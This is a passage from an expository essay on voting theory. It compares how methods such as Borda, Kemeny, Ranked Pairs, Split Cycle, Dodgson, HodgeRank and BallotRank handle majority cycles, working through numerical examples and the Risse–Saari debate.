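| | Original | After deleting triples | After projection |
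|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 24 | 2 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 26 | 4 | 8/3 |
| C over A | 20 | −2 | −10/3 |
| Cyclic part in each contest | 70/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

Deletion breaks the majority cycle and gives the same ranking as projection, ABC. It doesn't change the ranking part, but it leaves a cyclic part of 4/3 in each contest. The cyclic share of the squared length of the margins falls from 99% to 22%, while projection reduces it to zero.

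An advantage of deletion is that it leaves a group of real voters, whose preferences anyone can read, whereas projection can leave a margin of two thirds of a vote, which no electorate of four could produce. But deletion requires the ballots, and its result can depend on the order of the steps if it also cancels opposite ballots. In the four-voter election with ABC, BCA, CAB and BAC, deleting the triple first leaves one BAC voter, so B beats A. Deleting the opposite pair CAB and BAC first leaves ABC and BCA, so A and B tie. Projection puts B two thirds of a vote ahead of A in either case, and it does the same for the other four-voter profile with these tallies.

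### Cancelling cycles of votes

Whole cycles can also be removed without the ballots, by treating every vote in a pairwise contest as a separate item. Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023) do this in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*. They regard one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A as a tie, because each candidate has one vote in favour and one against. A vote for A over B and a vote for B over A also form a cycle, of length two. Their method removes as many votes as possible in cycles and ranks the candidates by the remaining votes.

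The 70 voters cast 210 pairwise votes. Removing a cycle never changes the sums of margins, so the remaining votes must still give sums of 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C. The smallest set of votes that does this has four votes for A over C and two for B over C, so the method removes the other 204. It places A and B above C but doesn't rank A against B. For Condorcet's 81 voters, the method leaves 40 votes for A over C and 56 for B over C, so again it doesn't determine whether A or B should win.

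Sometimes there are several ways to remove the most votes. In an example from Atkinson and colleagues, relabelled here, A over B, B over C, C over A, A over D and D over C each get one vote. The vote for C over A can cancel against the votes for A over B and B over C, or against those for A over D and D over C. Both choices remove three votes, but they leave different candidates out of the ranking. Averaging the two leaves half a vote for each of the other four preferences, which ranks A first and C last, with B and D between them and unranked against each other. This average is an example of a "strong" maximum circulation, which removes as many votes as possible while keeping as many distinct preferences as it can. Atkinson and colleagues prove that the resulting order is always unique and that solving a single network-flow problem finds it.

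Another option, which might seem more respectful of the voters, is to remove as few votes as possible. If the removed votes must form cycles, finding the smallest removal is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Two removals can also tie for smallest and rank the candidates differently. Atkinson and colleagues construct an example with eight candidates and 12 votes in which two removals of six votes each are tied. One leaves the first candidate above the third, and the other reverses them.

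They also suggest a compromise: cancel opposite votes first, then apply the method to the remaining margins. This always makes a Condorcet winner the sole winner. In Condorcet's election, the margins already form a ranking, so nothing more is removed and A wins. In the 70-voter election, removing 20 votes from each margin in the cycle leaves A ahead of B by 4 and B ahead of C by 6, so the ranking is ABC. The principle that cycles of votes are ties therefore allows A to beat B or the two to be left unranked, depending on which cycles are cancelled first, and anyone who accepts the principle still has to defend that choice.

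### Missing and unequal comparisons

All these calculations assume that every voter takes part in every contest. Film ratings, sports results and surveys seldom meet that condition. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) mentions a set of Netflix ratings with 99% of the possible entries missing. The Borda count needs complete and balanced data (*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, 2017), so Jiang and colleagues replace it with HodgeRank, a least-squares calculation.

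The idea is to give each candidate X a score s(X) so that differences between scores come as close as possible to the average results of the comparisons. Let n(X,Y) be the number of comparisons between X and Y, and let m(X,Y) be X's average margin per comparison. The scores minimize the sum, over all pairs that anyone compared, of

n(X,Y) × (s(X) − s(Y) − m(X,Y))².

A pair with ten comparisons therefore counts five times as much as a pair with two. At the minimum, each candidate's fitted margins, n(X,Y) × (s(X) − s(Y)), add up to the same total as the candidate's actual margins. This gives one linear equation per candidate.

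Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, prove that the solution is unique, apart from a constant added to every score, exactly when a chain of comparisons links every pair of candidates. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, we can't tell from the data how A and B compare with C and D. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, each candidate's score is proportional to the sum of its margins, so the method gives the Borda ranking.

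Sums of margins and least-squares scores can give different rankings when the number of people comparing each pair varies. Suppose ten people compare A with B and prefer A by 6 to 4, ten compare B with C and prefer B by 9 to 1, and only two compare A with C and split 1 to 1. The sums of margins are 2 for A, 6 for B and −8 for C, which puts B first. The least-squares scores are 9/35 for A, 7/35 for B and −16/35 for C, which puts A first.

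| Contest | Comparisons | Margin | Fitted margin | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 2 | 4/7 | 10/7 |
| B over C | 10 | 8 | 46/7 | 10/7 |
| C over A | 2 | 0 | −10/7 | 10/7 |

Adding up pairwise votes, as the Borda count does, puts B first with 13 votes to A's 7 and C's 2. B also wins a larger share of comparisons, 65% to A's 58%. But half of B's comparisons were against C, who is weak, while A met C only twice. Least squares accounts for this and puts A first.

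The result is sensitive to how many people compared A with C. If four people had compared them and split 2 to 2, B would be first. If ten had split 5 to 5, every pair would have been compared by the same number of people and the ranking would be BAC, as in the Borda count. If nobody had compared A with C, the scores would fit the tallies perfectly, with A 0.2 above B and B 0.8 above C. That fit wouldn't show that people's preferences were consistent, because the two remaining comparisons form no loop in which an inconsistency could appear.

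Singh and colleagues calculated how the pattern of comparisons affects the precision of the scores. They varied the number of items from 4 to 512 and kept the total number of comparisons equal to that of a complete design, which compares every pair. The complete design gave the most precise scores, and comparing items in a single chain gave the least precise, because errors accumulate along the chain. Knockout tournaments were nearly as precise as the complete design.

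With complete tallies, every cycle can be built from three-cycles, but this can fail when pairs are missing. If people compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there can be a cycle around all four candidates even though no three of them have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the cyclic part into "curl", which consists of three-cycles, and a "harmonic" part, which is consistent on every triangle of compared candidates but not around some longer loop. They suggest that if the harmonic part is small, the inconsistencies mostly concern items close together in the ranking. We might then trust the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items but not that of the 27th, 28th and 29th. This can be only a rule of thumb, because with complete tallies the harmonic part is always zero, even when a majority cycle includes the top and bottom candidates, as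 it does among the 70 voters.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the whole cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, they expect the ranking to reflect a majority consensus. If it is large, they conclude that the data have no reasonable overall ranking, and they stress that cycles may be a genuine feature of the preferences rather than an error. In the 70-voter election, least squares and Saari's method give the same ranking, ABC, and the same cyclic part, which accounts for 99% of the squared length. Saari would subtract that part and accept the ranking, but by Jiang and colleagues' standard its size is a reason not to rank the candidates.

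## Breaking cycles while keeping the majority winner

Many voting theorists think the cyclic part of the tallies does no harm unless the majorities actually form a cycle. They hold that a candidate who beats every rival, the Condorcet winner, should win however large the cyclic part is. They can still break the cycles that do form without affecting her. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, and she loses to nobody, so she can't belong to one.

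An election with 34 voters shows how this differs from removing the whole cyclic part. Fourteen voters rank the candidates ABC, 13 rank them BCA and 7 rank them CAB.

| Contest | Votes | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 21:13 | 8 | −3⅓ | 11⅓ |
| B over C | 27:7 | 20 | 8⅔ | 11⅓ |
| C over A | 20:14 | 6 | −5⅓ | 11⅓ |

The ranking part puts the candidates in the order BAC, which is the Borda ranking. Most methods that only break the cycle elect A.

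### Kemeny and Slater

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking closest to the voters' ballots. Saari and Merlin (2000) explain in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* that the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. For example, ABC is at distance 1 from BAC and 2 from BCA. Kemeny's method adds up each possible ranking's distances from all the ballots and picks the ranking with the smallest total. A ranking's total is also the number of pairwise votes it goes against, so the pairwise tallies are enough to find the ranking with the smallest total.

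| Ranking | Pairwise votes against it | Majority margins it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40 | 6 |
| BCA | 42 | 8 |
| BAC | 48 | 8 + 6 |
| CAB | 54 | 20 |
| ACB | 60 | 20 + 6 |
| CBA | 62 | 20 + 8 |

The losing sides in the three contests cast 34 votes in total, so a ranking goes against 34 votes plus the margin of each majority it overrides. ABC goes against the fewest because it overrides only C's 6-vote win over A. With three candidates, Kemeny's method always breaks a cycle by reversing the narrowest win and keeping the other two results. If the majorities already form a ranking, the method returns that ranking.

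Slater's method ignores the sizes of the margins and picks the ranking that overrides the fewest majorities. ABC, BCA and CAB each override one, so they tie.

### Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle

Nicolaus Tideman's Ranked Pairs, from 1987, goes through the majority wins from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the 34-voter election, it keeps B over C and then A over B. Those two wins put A above C, so it discards C over A and ranks the candidates ABC.

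Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, proposed, takes two steps:

1. In every cycle, find the win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several tie.
2. Discard all these wins together. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated candidate is a winner.

The 34 voters' preferences form one cycle, in which the weakest win is C over A. The method discards that win, leaving A's defeat of B and B's defeat of C, so only A is undefeated. A still doesn't defeat C, because more voters preferred C to A, so the method produces a winner but not a ranking of the candidates.

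A four-candidate example from Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, shows that the two methods can discard different wins.

| Win | Margin | Ranked Pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 11 | keeps | keeps |
| C over D | 9 | keeps | keeps |
| D over A | 7 | discards | discards |
| B over C | 5 | keeps | keeps |
| B over D | 3 | keeps | keeps |
| A over B | 1 | keeps | discards |

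Ranked Pairs gives the ranking ABCD. It discards D's win over A before it considers A's one-vote win over B, so keeping A's win over B creates no cycle. Split Cycle compares the original margins in every cycle. A's win over B is the weakest in both A→B→D→A and A→B→C→D→A, so the method discards it and leaves A and B undefeated. A lottery or runoff would then have to choose between them. Holliday and Pacuit prove that the Ranked Pairs winner is always among the Split Cycle winners.

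Split Cycle always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. It removes the weakest win from each cycle, so the remaining wins contain no cycle. If we start with any candidate and keep moving to someone who defeats the current one, we can never return to an earlier candidate, so we must eventually reach an undefeated one.

The method also confines the effects of a cycle to its members. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 3 votes, and all three beat D by 1. The cycle gives no reason to doubt the results against D, so D loses and the other three tie. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest, would choose D even though D loses to every other candidate.

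### Dodgson and Copeland

The method named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) elects the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. Ratliff (2002), in *A comparison of Dodgson's method and the Borda count*, measures closeness by the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on individual ballots that would make the candidate a Condorcet winner. If every member of a majority cycle beats everyone outside it, only its members can win.

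Dodgson's method changes just enough votes to give one candidate a win over every other, though it can leave a cycle among the rest. Each switch changes one margin by 2. A trails C by 6, so A needs 4 switches to beat C. B needs 5 to beat A, and C needs 11 to beat B. A wins because it needs the fewest switches.

Copeland's method ranks candidates by pairwise wins minus pairwise losses. Like Slater's method, it ignores the sizes of the margins. A, B and C each have one win and one loss, so they tie.

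### How much of the cycle to remove

Subtracting the same amount from all three wins in the cycle shows why A wins under some methods and B under others. Subtracting 6 turns C's win over A into a tie. Subtracting between 6 and 8 gives the ranking ABC. At 8, A and B tie, and beyond that B is ahead. The whole cyclic part is 11⅓, so subtracting it reverses both A's win over B and C's win over A. Kemeny's method and Ranked Pairs override only the 6-vote win, so they keep A's 8-vote win over B.

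The case for B depends on the results against C, since B beats C by 20 votes and A loses to C by 6. B also has fewer last places than A, 7 to 13, although A has 14 first places to B's 13. The case for A is that 21 of the 34 voters prefer A to B, so A would win if C withdrew.

### From Slater to Ranked Pairs

Aazami and Bray show that Slater's method, Kemeny's method and Ranked Pairs belong to one family. The p-ordering is the ranking that minimizes the sum of the margins it overrides, each raised to the power p.

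If p is 1, the sum is the total of the overridden margins, as in Kemeny's method. As p approaches 0, each term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of overridden majorities, as in Slater's method. If p is large enough, each margin's term is larger than the terms of all smaller margins combined, so the best ranking gives priority to the largest wins, as Ranked Pairs does. Aazami and Bray prove that every election whose margins are all different and nonzero has a value of p beyond which the p-ordering is the Ranked Pairs ranking.

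The choice of p can matter a great deal. Suppose B beats C by 15 and D by 13, C beats D by 11, and A beats B by 9 but loses to C by 7 and to D by 5. We can break every cycle by overriding A's win over B, which gives the ranking BCDA, or by overriding both of A's losses, which gives ABCD.

| | BCDA | ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden margins | 9 | 7 and 5 |
| Number of them (Slater) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum (Kemeny, p = 1) | 9 | 12 |
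| Sum of squares (p = 2) | 81 | 74 |

A comes last under Slater's and Kemeny's methods, but first under Ranked Pairs and when p is 2. Two small majorities can outweigh a larger one under Kemeny's method, but never under Ranked Pairs.

Aazami and Bray use powers because they require a continuous penalty that depends only on a margin's size, never falls as the margin grows, and gives the same ranking if we multiply every margin by the same number. Only powers and their multiples qualify. These conditions don't settle which p to use, so they don't settle whether A should be first or last.

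No p-ordering can give the ranking BAC for the 34 voters. If a ranking places B directly above A although A beats B, swapping the two removes one overridden margin and adds none, so ABC is better than BAC for every p. The Borda count can place a candidate directly above someone who beats her because it doesn't choose a ranking by adding up penalties for overridden majorities.

### Cycles and computation

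With three candidates, we can find the Kemeny ranking by checking all six possible rankings. The search can become very hard with many candidates, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard. Zwicker traces this difficulty to the cyclic part of the tallies. When that part is zero, the Kemeny ranking is the same as the Borda ranking, which we can find just by adding up scores and sorting them.

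To isolate the cause, Zwicker studies the related task of sorting candidates into ordered groups, as a hiring committee might sort applications into strong, middling and weak. An arrangement's score is the sum of the margins of candidates in higher groups over candidates in lower ones, and the aim is to maximize it.

If we split the candidates into a top and a bottom group, a cycle A→B→C→A with margins of 1 contributes nothing to the top group's total margin over the bottom group, wherever we place its members. This is because the cycle crosses from top to bottom as often as from bottom to top. For example, with A in the top group and B and C in the bottom one, A's win over B adds 1 and C's win over A subtracts 1. We can therefore ignore the cyclic part and sort the candidates by their Borda scores.

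With three groups, we can put A at the top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Going around the cycle now takes two steps down and one jump back up, so the cycle contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Reversing that order gives −1, and putting two candidates in the same group gives 0. When many cycles share candidates, a placement that is good for one cycle can be bad for another. Zwicker proves that sorting into three or more groups is NP-hard, even if the majorities form a ranking and all the cycles are hidden. The task is easy if the tallies have no cyclic part.

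Overt cycles, not hidden ones, make Kemeny's method hard to compute, because it simply returns the majority ranking when there is one. Some other methods that keep the Condorcet winner avoid this difficulty. Ranked Pairs needs only one pass through the sorted wins when all margins differ. Split Cycle counts A's win over B as a defeat if every chain of wins from B back to A includes a win with a smaller margin than A's over B. A standard algorithm for finding paths in networks can check this quickly.

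### BallotRank

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to score candidates using a random walk. From each candidate, the walk can stay or move to anyone who beats that candidate, and larger margins make a move more likely. The weight on staying is the sum of the candidate's winning margins divided by the sum of all candidates' winning margins. A candidate's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

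A Condorcet winner loses to nobody, so the walker never leaves her. She ends up with a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. To rank the others too, Todd and Volić let the walker occasionally jump to a random candidate. The jumps remove the guarantee that the Condorcet winner comes first, but she still came first in all of the more than 18,000 elections and polls they tested that had one.

For the 34 voters, the scores without jumps are 34.4% for B, 33.3% for A and 32.3% for C. So BallotRank gives the Borda ranking, BAC, even though it always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one win and one loss. BallotRank compares the ratios of the winning margin to the losing margin, which are 20/8 for B, 8/6 for A and 6/20 for C. The Borda count compares the differences between the two margins, which are 12, 2 and −14.

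Ratios and differences can also produce different winners, as they did in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson has the best ratio, 6.5 to Resnick's 1.86, and wins under BallotRank. He also wins if we drop the weakest result in the cycle. But Resnick has the larger difference, 258 to Hutchinson's 253, so removing the whole cyclic part would put Resnick first.

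Moving a candidate up on some ballots can lower her in the BallotRank result, a defect that Ranked Pairs avoids. In a 12-voter example from Todd and Volić, A rises on two ballots and falls from second place to third. They explain that a change in one contest alters how the walker moves through the whole network, which can help a rival more than it helps A.

### What remains of the cyclic part

Saari objects that Dodgson's and Kemeny's methods remove just enough of the cyclic part to break the cycle. For the 34 voters, Kemeny's repair requires lowering C's margin over A to zero. The margins are then 8, 20 and 0, which still have a cyclic part of 9⅓ in each contest. In their ranking part, B leads A by 1⅓. Saari expects such remnants to cause further trouble and cites conflicts between the two methods as evidence.

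Ratliff (2001), in *A comparison of Dodgson's method and Kemeny's rule*, showed that the two ideas of "closest" agree when there are three candidates, but that with four or more, the Dodgson winner can stand anywhere in the Kemeny ranking, even last. Klamler (2004), in *The Dodgson ranking and its relation to Kemeny's method and Slater's rule*, extended Dodgson's method to rank all the candidates and found that the Kemeny or Slater winner can hold any place in the Dodgson ranking.

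One of Ratliff's examples has 30 voters: 10 rank the candidates ABCD, 7 CDBA, 3 ADCB, 3 DCAB and 7 BDAC. A beats B by 2 and C by 10 but loses to D by 4. B beats both C and D by 4, and C beats D by 4. B needs only two switches to become the Condorcet winner and A needs three, so Dodgson's method elects B. The Kemeny ranking is ABCD because it overrides only D's win over A. A also wins the Borda count, by 49 points to B's 48.

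The reason is that Dodgson's method counts a candidate's losses but not the size of her wins. A's 10-vote win over C increases the number of switches C needs but doesn't reduce the number A needs. In the Borda count, the same win raises A's score relative to every other candidate's.

Ratliff uses Saari's decomposition to produce more extreme conflicts. He starts with a profile whose margins are entirely cyclic, so every positional method gives a tie. A wins under Dodgson's method because it needs 8 switches and the others need at least 11. He then enlarges this profile so that it alone still determines the Dodgson winner after he adds a small Basic part. The Basic part alone determines the positional rankings, so he can put A in any place in them, including last.

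The same problem affects committees. If we extend Dodgson's method to choose the committee of a given size that is closest to beating everyone outside it, the best single candidate may not belong to the best committee of two.

Kemeny's method stays closer to the Borda count. Saari and Merlin prove that the Borda count always ranks the Kemeny winner above the candidate Kemeny's method ranks last, and that Kemeny's method always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. Hannu Nurmi also credits Le Breton and Truchon (1997) with these results. No other positional method has this relationship with Kemeny's. For the 34 voters, the rankings ABC and BAC disagree about first place, but both put C last.

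Saari and Merlin also show that Kemeny's result can change abruptly. Suppose 400 voters rank the candidates ABC, 400 rank them CAB and 200 rank them BCA. B beats C and C beats A, each by 600 to 400, so ABC and CAB tie under Kemeny's method. If one ABC voter changes to BCA, C comes first. If one CAB voter changes to BCA instead, C comes last. The Borda count puts C second in both cases, with about 1,000 points to A's 1,200 and B's 800.

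Some of these objections are stronger than others. The abrupt change is a real drawback of breaking a cycle at its weakest win, because a tiny shift in the votes can make a different win the weakest. Ratliff's conflicts show that "closest" is too vague to identify one method, but they can't occur when there is a Condorcet winner, since both methods then rank her first. They therefore count more against particular ways of breaking cycles than against the principle that a Condorcet winner should win.

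### The case from spoilers

Holliday and Pacuit defend that principle by considering what happens when a new candidate enters. Suppose A would win without C, and a majority prefers A to C. They argue that A should still win when C joins, a condition they call stability for winners. If C makes A lose but doesn't win, C is a spoiler.

They illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the candidates Republican, Democrat, Progressive; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37. But instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat first and elects the Progressive, although the Democrat would have won if the Republican had not run.

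The Borda count also elects the Democrat here, so the example doesn't support removing less of the cyclic part. Condorcet's 81-voter election is a better test. A would beat B in a two-way race, but the Borda count elects B when C also runs. Since most voters prefer A to C, C is a spoiler by Holliday and Pacuit's definition. Saari can reply that C's presence reveals more about how voters see A and B, but he has to accept that a candidate whom most voters rank below A can make A lose.

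Stability for winners doesn't determine who should win in a three-candidate cycle. Among the 34 voters, A would win without C, but C beats A, so the condition doesn't apply to A. It doesn't apply to B or C either, for the same reason. Holliday and Pacuit therefore need a separate argument for electing A. They propose that when majorities conflict, a win should count only if its margin exceeds a threshold set just high enough to remove the conflict. If we require a margin of more than 6, A still beats B, B still beats C, and no cycle remains. They then see no reason to ignore the 8-vote majority for A over B.

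Holliday and Pacuit accept that a new candidate can sometimes change the winner. C would have beaten A by 20 to 14 if B hadn't run. A wins once B enters, which they consider fair because C loses to B by 20.

Kemeny's method and Ranked Pairs are also stable in another way. Aazami and Bray prove that removing the first or last candidate from a p-ordering leaves the others in the same order. If C withdraws from the ranking ABC, A stays ahead of B. C is also last in the Borda ranking BAC, but her withdrawal puts A ahead of B. Saari and Merlin acknowledge this advantage of Kemeny's method. They note that whatever Borda rankings we choose for each stage as candidates leave one at a time, some profile will produce them all, which can't happen under Kemeny's method. They still reject the method because they think it achieves this consistency by treating some groups of ballots as if voters with cyclic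 preferences had cast them.

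## The case for leaving majority results alone

Methods that keep the Condorcet winner rely on majority results that Saari considers distorted. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, defends using those results without correcting for a cyclic part. He also argues that neither side has a case that should convince the other.

### The principle Risse defends

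Risse distinguishes two ideas that are both called majority rule. The first is to combine the results of all the pairwise votes into a ranking, which is impossible when they form a cycle. Risse gives up this idea. The second, which he calls the Condorcet Proposal, is to choose the ranking supported by the most pairwise votes. In his example with 48 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 27 prefer A to C and 26 prefer C to B, so the ranking ACB has 33 + 27 + 26 = 86 votes. The next best, ABC, has 82, because only 22 voters prefer B to C.

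The ranking with the most votes for it also has the fewest against it, so the Proposal always agrees with Kemeny's method and therefore overrides majorities only when they form a cycle.

Risse supports the Proposal by extending two arguments for majority rule between two candidates. The first is that a majority vote lets as many people as possible have their way, and the Proposal does the same for pairwise votes. The second is Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. H. P. Young extended the theorem to several candidates, and the Proposal selects the rankings most likely to be correct.

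Risse accepts that the Borda count has arguments to match those for the Proposal. In Young's analysis, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best one if voters do only slightly better than chance. Risse concludes that several methods can be reasonable for the same decision, so some people lose who would have won under an equally good method. He calls this the multiplicity thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts him on Condorcet's side, but in this paper he defends electing the Condorcet winner only as one of several reasonable choices.

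### Saari's objections to majority voting

Saari objects that the Proposal sometimes selects several rankings at once and so leaves the group undecided. Risse answers that a tie is different from having no answer. Two-candidate votes can tie too, and nobody considers that a reason to abandon them.

Saari's complaint about abrupt changes applies here too. In an electorate of 17,000, a single extra voter can decide whether a candidate comes first or last. Risse replies that any majority decision can depend on a single ballot, and that a method for choosing rankings will naturally jump from one ranking to another. He calls it a fallacy to reject a method over one strange result without weighing the arguments for it. That rule is fair, but it protects every method with a few good arguments behind it, including ones Risse might oppose.

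Saari's third objection uses the example of a school with rising enrolment and 800 voters. Of these voters, 150 want larger classes with no raises and no new teachers, 300 want larger classes with raises, and 350 want new teachers and no change in class size. If they vote on each issue separately, raises lose by 500 to 300 and new teachers lose by 450 to 350. The 150 get what they want, although the other 650 wanted to help the teachers.

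Risse blames the questions put to the voters, because a voter who opposes raises may want new teachers or nothing, and a separate vote on raises lumps the two together. He gives the voters full rankings of the three plans, and the plan with raises then beats the hiring plan by 410 to 390 and the plan with neither by 440 to 360. With these rankings, the Borda count would choose the hiring plan, by 940 points to 850. Both methods choose a plan that helps the teachers, so the example is evidence against voting issue by issue but does not settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

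Risse partly accepts Saari's argument that pairwise votes lose the information that voters are rational. He thinks the argument works against chaining pairwise results together, and he grants that the Proposal could give a bad result if some voters had cyclic preferences. He would ask voters for rankings, so that nobody has to guess whether the tallies include votes from people with cyclic preferences.

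### Whether a Condorcet triple is a tie

Saari's case for cancelling triples starts from a two-candidate election in which Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40. Forty pairs of opposing voters cancel, and the remaining five decide the election. Risse accepts that opposite ballots also cancel when there are more candidates, but he doesn't accept that triples do. He notes that someone could question the cancelling of opposite ballots too, because ABC and CBA together might count as support for B, whom neither voter ranks last.

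Removing a triple takes away two votes for each step of its cycle and only one against, whereas removing the 40 pairs from the two-candidate election takes 40 votes each from Sally and Bill. A triple is a tie if we count places on the ballot, but it contains a 2:1 majority in every pair. Calling it a tie without qualification assumes that places are what matter, and the two sides disagree about that.

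A triple also favours some rankings over others. ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with five of its nine pairwise votes, while the three opposite rankings each agree with four. For someone choosing a ranking, the triple is therefore evidence for the first three over the others, although it doesn't favour any one of the three.

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, discusses an example from Saari and Merlin in which removing cycles changes the winner. Six voters rank the candidates ABC, five BCA, five CAB and three BAC. A beats B by 11 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 9, so Kemeny's method ranks them ABC. Removing five triples, each made up of one ABC, one BCA and one CAB ballot, leaves one ABC voter and three BAC voters, and B wins. Saari would say that these four voters reveal what the group wants. On Risse's view, A's loss is unsurprising because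 the removal discards ten votes for A over B and only five for B over A.

Risse suggests his own rule, which allows us to remove any group of ballots that ties every pairwise contest. With three candidates, such a group always consists of pairs of opposite ballots, but with four it may not. In the group ABCD, CBAD, ADCB, DBCA, BDAC and CDAB, no two ballots are opposites, yet every contest is tied 3 to 3. Removing the group changes neither the Borda ranking nor the Kemeny ranking. Both sides can therefore agree about groups that tie every pairwise contest. They disagree about groups that are tied only by position, meaning that each candidate appears equally often in each place on the ballot.

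To justify removing triples as well, Saari would have to say that a vote is meant to measure each candidate's standing in the rankings. That is the purpose of the Borda count, but someone who wants the best-supported ranking has no reason to share it. Risse concludes that "every look at 'the data' will be a look 'from somewhere'".

The same reasoning limits what defenders of majorities can claim, because anyone who insists on the 2:1 majorities assumes that pairs are what matter. Risse accepts this, so he thinks neither side defeats the other. His argument works well against Saari's claim that symmetry alone settles the question, but it gives much less support to the claim that the Condorcet winner must be elected. Both sides agree that three voters who form a triple have no single best candidate when they vote alone. They disagree about whether those voters may still tip the result of a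 larger election.

### Saari's reply

In his reply, *Which is better*, Saari objects that Risse's word "reasonable" has too little substance. Risse had supported the multiplicity thesis with a result by Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver, who showed that approval voting can elect the winners of almost any other method, depending on how many candidates each sincere voter approves of. In their abstract in Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Analysis and Design of Electoral Systems* (2004), Brams and Sanver add that even a Condorcet loser may be the most acceptable candidate. Saari objects that a sincere outcome can still be one that voters don't want. He is right that a test which a Condorcet loser can pass won't identify reasonable methods. But Risse can drop this support, because his main case rests on the separate arguments for Kemeny's method and for the Borda count.

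Saari stresses that one voter in 17,001, or even one in 17,000,001, can cause an abrupt change. This doesn't answer Risse, since one vote in 17 million can also decide an election between two candidates. The stronger part of Saari's objection is that a candidate falls from first place to last. Risse can explain that fall only by assuming that a method should choose among whole rankings, which a supporter of Borda needn't accept.

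Saari correctly points out that the Borda count can be computed by adding up pairwise votes, even for voters without rankings. Risse had written that the count is undefined for such voters, and so an argument about cyclic voters can't favour it. Saari and a co-author had used the pairwise method in engineering decisions, where cyclic data do occur. The correction doesn't affect Risse's remedy of asking voters for rankings.

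The reply also directly defends cancelling triples. Lehtinen quotes Saari as writing that a complete tie "reflects the principle that each voter's preferences are treated equally". But pairwise voting also treats the three voters equally, because each has one vote in each contest, so equal treatment of voters is no reason to count places rather than pairs.

Lehtinen objects that treating rankings equally ignores how strongly people feel. If the ABC voter has far more at stake than the other two, there is a case for electing A. He assigns utilities to the 19 voters that total 10.8 for A and 10.4 for B, although B wins the Borda count. The utilities are invented, and neither Kemeny's method nor the Borda count uses utilities, so the example is a reason to doubt the cancelling principle rather than to prefer majorities.

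Saari described triples more cautiously in the talk on which he based the reply, as ballots for which it is "arguable that the outcome is a tie". Risse could agree with that, because he denies only that the argument should persuade people who start from pairwise comparisons.

### Sixty voters against forty

The objection is stronger when the ballots contain no triples. Suppose 60 voters rank ABC and 40 rank BCA. This is the earlier election, which had three ABC voters and two BCA voters, with 20 times as many people.

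| Contest | Votes | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60:40 | 20 | −40/3 | 100/3 |
| B over C | 100:0 | 100 | 200/3 | 100/3 |
| C over A | 40:60 | −20 | −160/3 | 100/3 |

A is the first choice of 60% of the voters, but the Borda count elects B, by 140 points to 120. Projection turns A's 20-vote win over B into a 13⅓-vote loss, although there are no cyclic triples or pairs of opposite ballots to cancel. So Saari can't attribute A's win to a group of voters who are tied among themselves, and has to rely on the third of a vote that each ballot contributes to the cyclic part.

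Risse distinguishes the two methods by what they compare. The Proposal compares rankings, and here ABC has 220 pairwise votes, against 200 for BAC and 180 for BCA. The Borda count uses the same three tallies to compare candidates, and B has 140 votes to A's 120.

In this example, the jury argument favours B, the Borda winner, over A only if voters judge barely better than chance. Suppose that one of the six rankings is correct, that all six are equally likely beforehand, and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, independently of all other judgements. B is then more likely than A to be the best candidate only if that probability is between 50% and about 50.5%. Above that, A is more likely to be the best. With five voters instead of 100, the threshold is about 59%.

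### Running similar candidates

If C withdraws, A beats B by 60 to 40 under the Borda count as well. With C in the race, A gains 60 points, one from each voter who prefers A to C, but B gains 100, because everyone prefers B to C. Critics therefore argue that the Borda count rewards a party for running several similar candidates. B's party could nominate C, a less popular politician with the same views, just to help B.

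The tactic can overcome a majority of any size short of unanimity. Let a be the share of voters who prefer A to B, and suppose B's party adds k candidates whom every voter ranks directly below B. Per voter, A's score is then a(k + 1) and B's is k + 1 − a, so B wins if

k > (2a − 1) / (1 − a).

If 60% of the voters prefer A, one extra candidate is enough. If 75% do, it takes three, and if 90% do, it takes nine. John Q (2004) argues in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* that the Borda count would be unworkable without restrictions on who could stand.

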